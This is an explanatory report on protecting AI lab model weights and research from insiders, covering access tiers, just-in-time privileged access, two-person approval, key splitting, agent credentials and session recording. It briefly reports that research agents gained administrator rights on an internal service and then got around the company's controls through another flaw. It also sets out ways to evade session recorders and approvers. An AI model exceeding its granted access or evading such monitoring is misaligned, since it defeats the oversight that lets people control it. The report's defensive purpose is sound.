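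Some staff found this hard to work with, and City AM mentions slower collaboration. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. With only one list for a project, someone like Dr. Chen, who needs a single result, has to join the whole project or go without the result. Smaller compartments or written summaries would help, and Maginative reports that OpenAI later refined its approach. OpenAI said at the time that it was not responding to any particular breach.

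Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it had stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November 2026. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

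Many software companies keep their code in a single repository, or monorepo, so that engineers can reuse each other's work and, when they change a shared component, test everything that depends on it. Splitting the repository later is slow because projects have come to rely on each other's code. But someone who needs one small component may also be able to see everything around it. A company with a monorepo is therefore close to the flat lab for whatever the repository contains, even if it has strict project groups elsewhere.

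OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The two accounts are compatible except on how sensitive the shared code is. Outsiders can't settle that, since the critics are anonymous and OpenAI has an interest in playing down the problem. Hacktron says the monorepo was among the systems it reached in July 2026, which would mean the shared code was within an intruder's reach.

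A 2023 breach at OpenAI shows why the rule against writing downward matters. An outsider took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, employees had already posted the details where everyone at the company could read them, and the hacker did not need to break into any restricted group.

According to one of Reuters's sources, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. It is not clear how many of them, if any, are working on the repository.

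### When an AI assistant can read everything

OpenAI's monorepo was dense and complicated, which may have put off some attackers. As the NDTV account points out, AI agents can now search through that much material. Access that was harmless only because nobody had time to use it therefore becomes dangerous, even if who has access stays the same.

An assistant with its own account is a bigger problem. Suppose the example lab connects one to all ten compartments so that it can give good answers, and lets every employee use it. A researcher who could open 15 percent of the research can now ask about all of it, and so can a salesperson. At the same invented rate of 0.1 percent per account, the chance that a thief gets into at least one of the 3,000 accounts in a year is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. The lab is worse off than it was without compartments, when only the 400 researchers could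 reach the research. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, the assistant reads at the highest level and writes downward whenever it answers someone with less access.

The assistant should run each search with the access rights of the person asking, so that a document they can't open never reaches the model. This is safer than relying on an instruction to keep secrets, since a persistent user may find a wording that gets past it. The system should check the person's rights at the time of the question, because a copy of last month's permissions will still include people who have since left the compartment. Any answer the assistant saves also needs the labels of all the documents it drew on.

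Training the lab's assistant on ALPINE documents creates a harder problem, because the information becomes part of the model's weights and no search filter can remove it for some users and keep it for others. The simplest solution is to treat the model as an ALPINE item and let only ALPINE members use it. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that at ISL2 companies should review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary. At ISL4 they rule out coding assistants that send sensitive work to an outside vendor.

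Even an assistant that respects every permission will quickly find whatever people forgot to restrict. If the calendars and messages that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's Codex about were open to all staff, a filter based on his permissions would have let the answers through. A lab should correct its access labels before it connects an assistant. It can find gaps by logging in to an account that shouldn't have access to any secrets and asking the assistant for them.

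### Contractors, data-centre staff and evaluators

Outsiders need tiers too. Contractors should not get the internal tier automatically, as ordinary staff do, since someone who labels data doesn't need the company's planning documents. If they need restricted material, the lab should add them to the access list by name and require the same checks it would run on an employee. The contract has to allow for these checks, and it should require the contracting firm to report immediately when one of those people leaves, because the lab may not find out otherwise.

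Data-centre technicians replace drives and cables and don't need to read any data, so they can have a very low information tier and still be able to carry a disk out of the building. The lab should sort them by which rooms and racks they may access. Encrypting the drives and storing the keys elsewhere makes a stolen disk useless, although data in the memory of a running machine may still be exposed. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add tamper sensors on server racks and, where the hardware supports it, memory encryption. When a lab rents its computing power, as many do, the technicians work for the cloud provider. The lab can't vet them itself and has to rely on the provider's promises.

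Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, may need some of the most sensitive access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions and see the answers. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access includes the weights, design and training data. At the example lab, black-box access might require only the restricted tier, but white-box access would involve the critical tier.

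The framework draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google, which has an interest in how much evaluators get to see. It compares six types of access against seven risks, including model theft and "access persistence", which can mean a login that still works after the evaluation ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting access to what the evaluation needs and to a set period. They also acknowledge the risk that developers withhold so much for security reasons that evaluators can't do their job properly.

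Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, are hard to fit into compartments. A dangerous ability could come from any project, so they may need to see several or all of them, which puts them among the few people whose accounts expose everything. The lab can reduce the risk by having them read sensitive material only on its own machines and by reviewing what they take out. Someone outside the team that built a model should decide what its evaluators may see, since the team could use security as an excuse to hide a bad result.

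### How tiers and lists go wrong

Access lists tend to grow because people notice when a colleague lacks access but rarely notice when a colleague has too much. Suppose each researcher at the example lab joins one new compartment a year and never leaves the old ones. After four years, the average researcher has gone from 1.5 memberships to 5.5, and the average account can reach 55 percent of the research, compared with 100 percent in a flat lab.

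Access reviews often fail to remove people who no longer need access. An owner who receives 60 names every three months is likely to approve them all, because checking each one takes time and removing someone may annoy them. It works better to drop names unless the owner confirms them. The review should also show when each person last opened anything in the compartment. Someone who hasn't used their access for 90 days can probably lose it, as long as they can get it back quickly.

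Over-labelling has a similar cause. Employees may get into trouble for labelling a document too low, but they usually hear nothing if they label it too high. Suppose 2,000 of a lab's 100,000 documents deserve the "highly restricted" label, but cautious staff give it to 40,000. If alerts are spread evenly across the labelled documents, 19 of every 20 alerts that security staff review will concern documents that don't deserve the label. Researchers also learn that the label means little and become careless with the documents that do matter. The lab can check a sample of labels each month and correct those that are too high as readily as those that are too low.

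The hardest failure to prevent is someone working out a secret by combining harmless items. A dashboard might show that one team has booked most of the lab's chips for eight weeks, a job advertisement might ask for experience with a particular training method, and the calendar might list a launch meeting in spring. Each item could reasonably carry the lowest label, but together they suggest what the lab is training, how, and when it will be ready. Even the careful summaries Dr. Chen receives could reveal a secret if she asked for enough of them, and an AI assistant makes this kind of combining much faster.

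Bell and LaPadula's rules don't prevent someone from combining items they have permission to read to learn something sensitive. A lab can give a collection a higher classification than the items in it, for example by letting staff see their own team's chip bookings but not the whole schedule. However, it can do this only for combinations that someone has thought of, and even 100 harmless items make 4,950 possible pairs.

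## Granting privileged access only when it is needed

Tiers alone do not stop any of the 120 administrators in the example lab's critical tier from opening weight storage at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. These administrators have standing access, meaning their rights stay on whether or not they use them. Just-in-time access keeps those rights off by default and turns them on for a couple of hours when a task requires them.

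Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce this control at ISL3. They want administrators to work with "short-lived, scoped credentials" or temporary roles, each tied to a justification such as a ticket. The system should then remove the privileges automatically and keep a record of their use. The control follows from the principle of least privilege, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes in its catalogue of security controls. NIST's wording, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as the users themselves. Standing access violates the principle most of the time, because few administrators have a task that needs it at any given hour.

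### One request from start to finish

Suppose a server that stores model weights starts reporting disk errors, and an engineer needs privileged access to move its files to another machine. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a widely used product for controlling such access, shows how her request would work.

In Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a person can ask for a role only if someone has already made them eligible for it. An eligible assignment lets them make that request, while an active assignment gives them the role itself. The system records who made them eligible, for which role, why and until when.

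She then picks a role from those open to her and writes a reason for the request. According to Microsoft's guide to activating roles, she can also limit the request to particular resources and set a later start time. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, suggests a two-hour grant for work that takes an hour and a half. The request record holds her identity, the role, the resources, her reason, the ticket number, the start time and the duration.

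According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, the ticket number field in Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is for information only, and PIM does not compare it with any ticketing system. A requester could enter an old ticket number or make one up. A lab should add its own check that the ticket is open, belongs to the requester and concerns the server they want to access.

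The system then checks the person, the device, the time and the target. PIM can require a second login factor, but may skip the prompt if she gave one earlier in the session. A stricter setting makes her log in again to activate a role, after which she can activate others for ten minutes without another login. The company can also require a managed laptop. Microsoft warns that this check applies only at activation, so she could then use the role from another machine unless a separate rule covers everything she does. For the time check, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* suggests restricting accounts to certain days or hours. The target check confirms that her role covers the server she named. The log should keep the result of every check, including failures, because a run of failed requests may be the first sign that someone else is using her account.

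If the role requires approval, the request goes to approvers the company has chosen. PIM has no default approvers, and Microsoft recommends naming at least two, who don't have to be administrators. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* rules out approving one's own request and asks the approver to enter a justification, so the record shows who decided, when and why. If approvers don't act within 24 hours on a request for a role in Microsoft's identity service, the engineer has to submit it again.

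After approval, PIM adds the role to her account within seconds. Other systems issue a temporary password, certificate or token that expires at a set time. The lab should log each credential's identifier, what it gives access to and when it expires, so that investigators can match later activity to this request.

She moves the files while the lab records her session. When the two hours are up, PIM removes the role, again within seconds, unless she has already given it back. Some applications cache the role and continue to let her in. For weight storage, the lab should test whether access ends on time and log when it does.

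Finally, a reviewer compares the request with what the requester did. If she asked to move files from one server to another, for example, she would have to explain a copy on a third server. If nobody makes that comparison, an insider who wants to give a false reason only has to invent one.

An employee granted privileged access for two hours may need it for only 20 minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore also ask for privilege bracketing at ISL3. The employee does her routine work from a low-privilege account, switches explicitly into privileged mode for a specific task, and switches back as soon as it is done. This keeps her from reading email while she has rights over weight storage, when a malicious link could do the most damage.

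### What shorter access achieves

With standing access, the lab's 120 administrators hold 120 × 168 = 20,160 privileged person-hours a week. If their work requires only 60 two-hour grants a week, the total falls to 120 person-hours, a 168-fold cut. That is an average of one hour a week per administrator, and if all the grants fall in working hours, nobody holds privileged rights at night or at the weekend. If each grant involves 20 minutes of privileged work, bracketing reduces the total to 20 person-hours.

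This helps greatly against stolen accounts, such as those Hacktron used. An intruder who enters an administrator's account at a random moment has a 1 in 168 chance of finding the rights switched on. Otherwise the intruder has to request them by inventing a reason, passing the device check and convincing an approver, who may call the real engineer.

An intruder who is already inside an administrator's account can do better than 1 in 168 by waiting for the owner to activate the role. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026), based on the firm's tests of its clients' systems, points out that PIM protects only the moment of activation. With sixty grants a week among 120 administrators, each administrator receives one every two weeks on average. If grants come at random, an intruder who stays for two weeks has a 63 percent chance (1 − e^−1) of being there for at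 least one. The lab can shorten the stay by ending ordinary login sessions every day.

Just-in-time access does much less to stop an insider who has a plausible reason to ask for it. The engineer's server really is failing, and she has an open ticket and her own laptop. She can move the files as promised and make an extra copy in the same two hours. The approver sees nothing wrong with the request because everything in it is true.

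A short access window limits how much an insider can take. At one gigabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take three access grants, but at ten gigabits per second it would take only 27 minutes. The lab therefore needs to limit how fast data can leave weight storage as well as how long each grant lasts.

At the invented rate of one theft per 1,000 accounts a year, the 120 administrators had an 11 percent chance of at least one theft in a year. Suppose hijackers account for half of that rate and the accounts' owners for the other half. Cutting only the hijackers' half by a factor of 168 lowers the chance to about 6 percent. Shortening the access windows further would barely reduce it, because almost all the remaining risk comes from owners, who are entitled to request access.

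### Approval by a second person

Second-person approval is meant to stop some of those people. NIST calls it dual authorisation, or two-person control, and defines it as requiring two authorised people to approve a privileged command or other chosen action before it can run. Approving individual commands is stricter than approving a two-hour grant of access, because the approver of a copy command can see which file is going where but the approver of a grant does not see what happens during it.

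Approving each privileged command instead of each session is much more work. If each of the lab's 60 weekly sessions involved 30 privileged commands, approvers would face 1,800 decisions a week instead of 60. The lab should probably require command-level approval only for a few actions, such as copying weights to a new location, changing access rules and switching off session recording.

Approvers also need to understand what they are approving. For changes to important systems, another NIST control, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, calls for two qualified people who can tell whether the change is correct and are both accountable for it. A manager who doesn't understand storage can confirm that the engineer is working on the fault, but not that she needs the rights she requested to repair it.

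Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce a dual-person rule at ISL4, so that nobody may access the most sensitive insights alone. At ISL5 they add a two-person rule for carrying data between physically separate compartments, with checks on the storage device and its contents before and after the transfer. Anthropic says it already requires two-party authorisation for access to model weights.

#### How often a bad request gets through

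Let r be the share of requests that approvers accept without reading, and m the chance that a careful approver misses a bad one. A bad request passes if nobody reads it, or if someone reads it and misses the problem, so the probability is

P = r + (1 − r)m

With r = 0.8 and m = 0.3, P is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Training approvers until they never miss anything they read would lower P only to 0.80. Getting them to read 80 percent of requests instead of 20 percent would lower it to 0.44, even with m unchanged.

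In the example lab, approval at P = 0.86 would reduce the yearly chance of theft from about 6 percent to 5 percent. If approvers read nine requests in ten, P falls to 0.37 and the yearly chance of theft falls to about 2 percent. The lab has time for this, since sixty requests at five minutes each take five hours a week, spread over several people.

The best evidence on how people behave comes from a different setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. This doesn't mean r is 0.97, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too.

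A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax's account of Anthropic's results, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so about 86 percent got through. This matches the example above by coincidence, since the example's inputs are invented. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

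Anthropic used the comparison to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. People approving commands for their own coding work may also be less careful than colleagues guarding model weights. Still, attention that fades over 50 prompts would probably fade over a year of routine access requests. A lab can measure its own P by planting requests whose reasons don't match their tickets and counting how many are approved.

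A second approver helps less if they can see the first one's decision. If two people decided independently, both would approve a bad request 74 percent of the time (0.86²), compared with 86 percent for one person. But someone who sees that a colleague has already approved a request has less reason to read it. If that raises the share of requests the second person approves without reading (r) to 0.95, the pair approves 83 percent of bad requests. The system should hide each approver's decision until both have decided.

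An insider who can reword a refused request and send it to someone else has a 98 percent chance of approval within two attempts, if each attempt succeeds with probability P = 0.86. The second request should therefore go to the person who refused the first, or to the security team with the refusal attached.

#### Collusion and friendly approvers

Suppose the lab has five approvers. Four read every request but still approve 30% of the bad ones, and the fifth approves everything without reading it. If the system picks an approver at random, a bad request passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If the requester picks, they can choose the fifth approver, and the request always passes. Sending the request to all five doesn't solve this when one answer is enough, because the approver who doesn't read will usually answer first. One answer is enough in PIM, according to Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1)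 Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation*.

Random selection from a pool of qualified people is better, as long as the pool excludes anyone who reports to the requester and would find it awkward to refuse. It also makes collusion harder. If a dishonest engineer has one accomplice among 20 approvers, a given request has only a 5 percent chance of reaching that accomplice. NIST suggests rotating approval duties for the same reason. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add mandatory holidays and rotation for people in powerful roles, so that someone else regularly takes over their work and may notice something wrong.

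Two people who cooperate can still defeat a two-person rule. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes separation of duties as reducing the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". But the rule forces an insider to recruit someone, and that person may report them.

An insider who controls the approval system can get privileged access without an accomplice. People who can edit PIM's login policies can remove the conditions for activating a role, and Microsoft advises companies to treat them as highly privileged. Tenable recommends requiring approval for the role that controls all other role assignments. In its text on separating duties, NIST adds that people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs, since they could then give themselves rights and erase the evidence.

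### Splitting a key among several people

An approval rule is only a software setting, but a lab can use cryptography to ensure that one person's access is not enough. In threshold cryptography, several people or devices hold shares of a secret key, and a minimum number of them must take part before anyone can use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list threshold cryptography at ISL3 for the most sensitive keys and operations, one level below their dual-person rule for insights.

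In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a secret among several people. The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The lab draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives three people one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three people instead of two, the lab uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

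Putting the shares back together leaves the whole key on one computer, at least briefly, and an insider with access to that computer could copy it. In more advanced schemes, each holder's device does part of the decryption with its own share, and the system combines the results without assembling the key.

The lab must also decide how many shares to create. If each holder is reachable 90 percent of the time, a scheme that needs two of three holders works 97 percent of the time. A scheme that needs three of five works 99 percent of the time and takes three conspirators to defeat instead of two, but the lab must protect five shares.

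Threshold cryptography protects weights only while they are encrypted. A server has to hold the weights in usable form to run a model, and an administrator of that server may be able to copy them without touching the key. The people who hold shares of the key can also agree to a decryption without reading the reason for it, just as approvers of access requests do.

### Emergency access

NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation when safety depends on an immediate response. A lab's emergencies will usually be more ordinary, such as a customer-facing service failing at three in the morning while the approvers are asleep, or the identity system breaking so that nobody can request access. Emergency access, which engineers call break-glass access, bypasses normal approval in these situations. The NIST catalogue permits an "audited override" of access controls, but only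 under conditions and by roles that the organisation has defined.

The example lab could keep two emergency accounts that work even when its normal login system is down, with the physical login key for each in a different safe. Using either account would immediately alert the security team and the head of infrastructure. Session recording would stay on despite the outage. The account would switch off automatically after two hours. NIST's reason for automating this step, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*, is that administrators would otherwise do it at their own convenience. The next working day, someone who had no part in the incident would compare the recording with the outage, and the lab would replace the login key.

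A dishonest administrator has reason to prefer emergency access, because no approver can refuse it. The only obstacles are the alarm and the review, and both become ineffective if staff use emergency access every week. Slow approval is probably the usual cause of overuse. An engineer who has waited four hours for an answer will be tempted to declare an emergency, so a lab needs an approver on call at all hours.

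The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* includes emergency accounts among the types that organisations may wish to prohibit. A company whose customers rely on its models could hardly prohibit them on the systems that serve those models, but it might on a research cluster where repairs can wait until morning.

### How just-in-time access fails

A company can buy a system like PIM and still keep most of its standing access. Compass Security finds organisations that have paid for PIM but don't use it, and others that apply it to the best-known administrator role while leaving equally powerful roles permanently active. Some also treat PIM as an excuse to skip other protections.

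Access windows are often too long. In many environments Compass Security assessed, the maximum was more than four hours, and users tended to accept the duration the form suggested. PIM allows up to 24 hours for cloud resources. If the example lab's 60 weekly grants each lasted that long, they would total 1,440 person-hours, and the 168-fold cut would shrink to 14-fold. Compass Security recommends two to four hours for the most powerful roles and ten to twelve for lower roles that people use all day.

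It also advises against requiring approval for lower roles, since constant requests tire approvers without adding much security. Automatic approval still records the access and sets an end time, which helps against stolen accounts but does almost nothing against an insider. The lab therefore has to make sure that no automatically approved role leads to the weights, even indirectly.

PIM can be set to allow permanent eligibility. An administrator who moved to the product team two years ago may then have no active rights but still be able to request them. Eligibility should have an end date, as compartment membership does, and the lab should withdraw it sooner from people who never use it.

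Service accounts, which programs use for jobs such as backup and monitoring, are easy to overlook. The programs run at all hours and can't answer a login prompt, so companies often give the accounts permanent rights and a stored password. Anyone who can read that password effectively has standing access. Thirty such accounts at the example lab would hold 30 × 168 = 5,040 privileged hours a week, 42 times as many as all the human administrators together. The lab could instead issue each program a new credential for each job. If every job ran for an hour a night, the 30 accounts would need only 210 privileged hours a week.

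Expiry also fails if the user has kept another way to get in. When a grant ends, the user loses the role, but a long-lived key they saved in a script or a new account they created during the grant may still work. Administrators should therefore never see the underlying passwords, and after each privileged session the lab should check whether anything created during it still works.

| Failure | What to measure | Sign of trouble at the example lab |
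|---|---|---|
| Long windows | Time granted compared with time spent on privileged work | Most grants run for the maximum, whatever the task |
| Automatic or unread approval | Share of requests approved by no one or within ten seconds; share of planted bad requests that pass | More than a third of planted requests pass |
| Friendly approvers | Largest share of one person's requests that a single colleague approved | One colleague approved nine out of ten |
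| Permanent eligibility | Eligible people who have not activated a role in 90 days | 40 of the 120 administrators |
| Service accounts | Privileged hours held by software each week | Thousands of hours, against 120 for people |
| Copied credentials | Privileged actions that match no open grant | Any at all |
| Overused emergency access | Emergency uses with no matching outage; typical wait for approval | More than one such use a quarter |

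### When AI agents ask for access

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that fixed credentials are not good enough for sensitive systems, and that AI agents should get access only for the duration of a task, with human approval where appropriate. Giving an agent broad, permanent rights is easier, because it chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal and nobody can list in advance everything it will need.

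#### A separate identity

Each AI agent needs its own identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts two ways for an agent to act for a person. Under impersonation, the agent uses the person's credentials, so the log can't show which of them took an action. Under delegation, the agent carries a token that names both, so if a file leaves weight storage, an investigator can tell whether an engineer copied it or an agent did so on her behalf.

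Shared credentials cause a similar problem among agents. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that many research workloads had by design used the same credential for an internal software service. In early July, after agents had gained administrator rights on that service, the company revoked agents' credentials, removed the shared one from new workloads and restricted the types of request that agents could make. These changes were sensible but insufficient, because within days agents got around the company's controls through a different flaw in the same service. OpenAI has since announced tighter limits for high-risk workloads and common monitoring of identity and access systems across its research environments.

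#### No more rights than the person delegating

Like the lab's search assistant, an agent should have no more rights than the person it works for, and usually it should have far fewer. If P is the set of things the person may do and T the set of things the task requires, the agent's rights A should satisfy

A ⊆ P ∩ T

The engineer may be allowed to administer 50 servers, but an agent helping her with one failing disk needs access only to that server and the one receiving the files. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends taking P from a company's existing access rules instead of writing a second set for agents, which would soon stop matching the first.

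Many current tools grant the full set of permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a common type of GitHub access token that lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Agents also don't reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. In a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, cited in the same paper, six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. The access system therefore has to enforce the limit, so that the agent's choices can't alter it.

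Agents can also pass work to other agents, and the rights they pass on should never exceed their own. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs that enforce this with signed tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen. Some other designs in the survey never give the agent a credential, so it has none to copy. In one of them, a person approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian, which holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out exactly that operation.

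Withdrawing access is more complicated when several people share an agent. If two engineers have authorised it and one leaves, the agent may still need to work for the other. One scheme in the survey keeps access to a shared agent open while at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. The lab would still have to remove any rights that came only from the person who left.

#### More requests than people can read

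*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a form of just-in-time access in which an agent receives authority for one action at a time, lasting seconds instead of hours. The agent first proves its identity with a credential that grants no other access. The system then checks the requested call, including who delegated the work and whether the details fit the policy, and issues authority for that call only.

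The paper also identifies a gap that resembles PIM's unchecked ticket field. Systems have no widely adopted way to express the purpose a person approved. A server can enforce "read this folder until three o'clock", but it can't easily check whether reading the folder helps to repair a disk.

People can't fill that gap by checking every action. If the example lab ran 200 agents and each made 50 requests a day, approvers would face 10,000 requests a day. At one minute each, reading them would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working full time. In practice, approvers would stop reading the requests, and both r and the chance that a bad request passes would approach 1.

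People seem to judge whole plans more carefully than single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. Some of that difference may be because users wanted a different plan, not because they spotted a danger. Even so, a lab could ask a person to approve a task and its limits once, and have software block anything outside them.

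Software could also screen each request. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands that people mostly missed. If a similar classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless requests, it would send roughly 100 of the 10,000 to human approvers each day, which one person could read at five minutes each. But the commands in that test were dangerous in themselves, and an ordinary-looking request to copy a file for the wrong reason would be much harder to detect. If the classifier ran on the same model as the agent, it might also miss the same things the agent does.

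Microsoft does not allow non-human accounts to approve requests in Privileged Identity Management (PIM). A lab that uses PIM can have a classifier screen requests before approvers see them, but a person must still decide each request for a role that requires approval.

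## Recording privileged sessions and reviewing the records

Someone who approves two hours of access to weight storage doesn't see what the engineer does with it, so session recording captures her commands, screen, file transfers and queries for another person to check later. Recording rarely stops a theft in progress. An insider on a fast connection could copy a model in under half an hour, and a reviewer who opened the recording the next morning would be too late. But the lab would know who took what, and an insider who expects to be identified may not try.

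NIST's catalogue of security controls lists session recording as a separate control, called session audit. Under this control, organisations should be able to record, view, hear or log a user's session in circumstances they define, and should involve lawyers in planning it. NIST's guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-14 Session Audit*, mentions keystrokes, websites visited and file transfers, and describes session audit as an addition to ordinary event logging. For example, an event log might show that an engineer opened weight storage at 10:02, while a session recording would show the copy command she typed at 10:09.

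Even companies that sell cloud services to the US government don't necessarily need to record privileged sessions. FedRAMP, the programme that approves those services, sorts NIST's controls into three baselines. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* includes event logging in all three baselines but doesn't include session audit in any of them.

### From login to stored record

The engineer with the failing disk first connects to a gateway, a server between her laptop and the machines she administers. The storage server accepts connections only from the gateway. The gateway checks her identity and her two-hour grant, then passes on her commands and sends back the results. A recorder on either the gateway or the storage server keeps a copy of the commands and results.

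The contents of the copy depend on the type of connection. Gateways sold by the company Teleport record everything displayed in a text terminal. For a remote desktop they capture the screen and the mouse but not the keystrokes, and for a database they capture the queries. For an internal web application they keep only a log of requests.

A terminal recording plays back like a film, so it is hard to search. Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* describes an optional mode that adds structured records from the operating system's kernel. In the guide's sample, one record identifies the user and server and shows that the user ran curl, a program for transferring data, with a particular web address. A second record, logged a hundredth of a second later, gives the network address that curl contacted. Both have the same session ID, so an investigator can link them. The sample records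 have no field for the access grant. A lab should add one so that a reviewer can compare what the engineer did with the reason she gave for needing access.

By default, the enhanced mode records commands and network connections but not disk activity. A lab guarding weights would want the disk records too, since they can show activity that never appears on the screen. But they take up far more space, because one training job may open thousands of files.

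Teleport normally records a session on the server where the engineer is working, because encryption hides the traffic from the gateway. But the engineer administers that server and could interfere with the recorder. Recording at the gateway prevents this, but the gateway then has to decrypt the traffic, and anyone who breaks into it can read other people's sessions and steal their keys. Teleport considers gateway recording less secure, but it may be the better choice for a lab worried mainly about its own storage administrators, provided that different people run the gateway.

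In Teleport's synchronous mode, the recorder sends each event to a central server as it happens, and the session ends if an event can't get through. In asynchronous mode, the recording stays on the local disk until the session is over, so an engineer with full control of that machine could have two hours to damage the recording. Encrypting it before it reaches the disk makes it hard to edit convincingly, but she could still delete the file.

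Weight storage should therefore use synchronous recording, except for emergency accounts. If an outage takes down the central server, synchronous recording would disconnect the engineer trying to repair it. Asynchronous recording lets her keep working and uploads the recording later. If a recording is missing after emergency access, the lab should treat it as a security incident until someone explains it.

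### Making the record hard to alter

Recordings have to be stored where the people recorded can't alter or delete them. Some default settings protect them poorly. Red Hat's *Getting started with Session Recording on RHEL* says that RHEL 8, a widely used version of Linux, keeps recordings in memory by default and loses them all when the machine restarts. With that default, an administrator could erase the evidence by rebooting.

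NIST lists several stronger ways to protect the records, including storing them on a physically separate system, using cryptography, keeping them on write-once media and requiring two people to approve a deletion. FedRAMP requires the first two only in its strictest baseline and does not require the other two in any baseline.

A hash chain is a common form of cryptographic protection. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and changing a single letter of the record changes the code. In a chain, each new code depends on the new record and on the code before it:

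hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ the previous code and H the hash function. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the records 12, 45 and 30 give the codes 12, 29 and 33. If an insider changes the 45 to 44, the codes become 12, 28 and 26, and anyone who wrote down the final 33 can tell something is wrong. In the toy version, the insider could hide the change by also changing the 30 to 37, which brings the last code back to 33. Real hash functions make this practically impossible.

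An insider who controls the whole archive can also change a record and recalculate every code after it. The lab can make this detectable by regularly sending the latest code to a system that a different team or an outside company runs. If it does so every ten minutes, an insider can rewrite at most the last ten minutes unnoticed. The outside copy also reveals when someone has deleted records from the end of the chain, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no visible fault.

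Hash chains reveal tampering but can't restore the original record, so the lab also needs a copy that nobody can overwrite. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for storing security logs and access records on one-time programmable media, which physically can't be erased or written twice. Cloud companies sell a software version that blocks deletion of a file before a set date. A lab using it should check who can lift the rule or close the account.

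Neither method helps with events that the recorder never captured.

### What recorders miss in AI work

Session recording suits an administrator who types one command at a time and waits for the output, but much of the work at an AI company isn't done that way.

A researcher usually starts a training run by submitting a job to a scheduler, a program that waits for free chips and then runs the code. The session recording shows the command that submitted the job, but the code runs after the session has ended, often under another account, and could copy weights along with its normal output. Teleport warns of a similar gap for commands that background services run. A lab therefore also has to save the submitted code, log the files it read and the addresses it contacted, and link these records to the person who submitted the job.

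Researchers also do a lot of their work in notebooks, which are browser documents that mix notes with runnable code. A gateway that treats the notebook as an ordinary web application may log the requests without keeping the code, so someone could run a few lines, delete them and save a notebook that looks harmless. The notebook server itself needs to log each piece of code when it runs.

Scripts can hide what a user does, even in a terminal. A command such as "python train.py" shows only a file name, and according to Teleport, its standard recordings capture what a script prints but not the commands inside it. Users can also encode a command so that its readable form never appears. The enhanced mode records any separate programs that a script starts, but a Python script can read and alter a file without starting another program, and the command record then shows only that Python ran. The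 lab should keep a copy of each script as it was when it ran, because the user can edit the file afterwards.

Insiders can also hide commands from session recordings. Terminals normally show what the user types, but turn off this "echo" while someone enters a password. An insider can turn it off on purpose and type commands that never appear in a recording of the screen. Recording keystrokes doesn't always solve this. SIMP's *Session Audit*, the guide to an open-source security toolkit, says its tools stop recording whenever echo is off, to avoid capturing passwords.

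Recording is also least reliable for the users with the most privileges. Red Hat warns that the root user, who has full control of a Linux machine, can get around the recorder. Teleport adds that such users can disable the software the recorder depends on, tamper with the operating system or open a tunnel to another machine. An alert should therefore go off if the recording suddenly stops while a user still has access.

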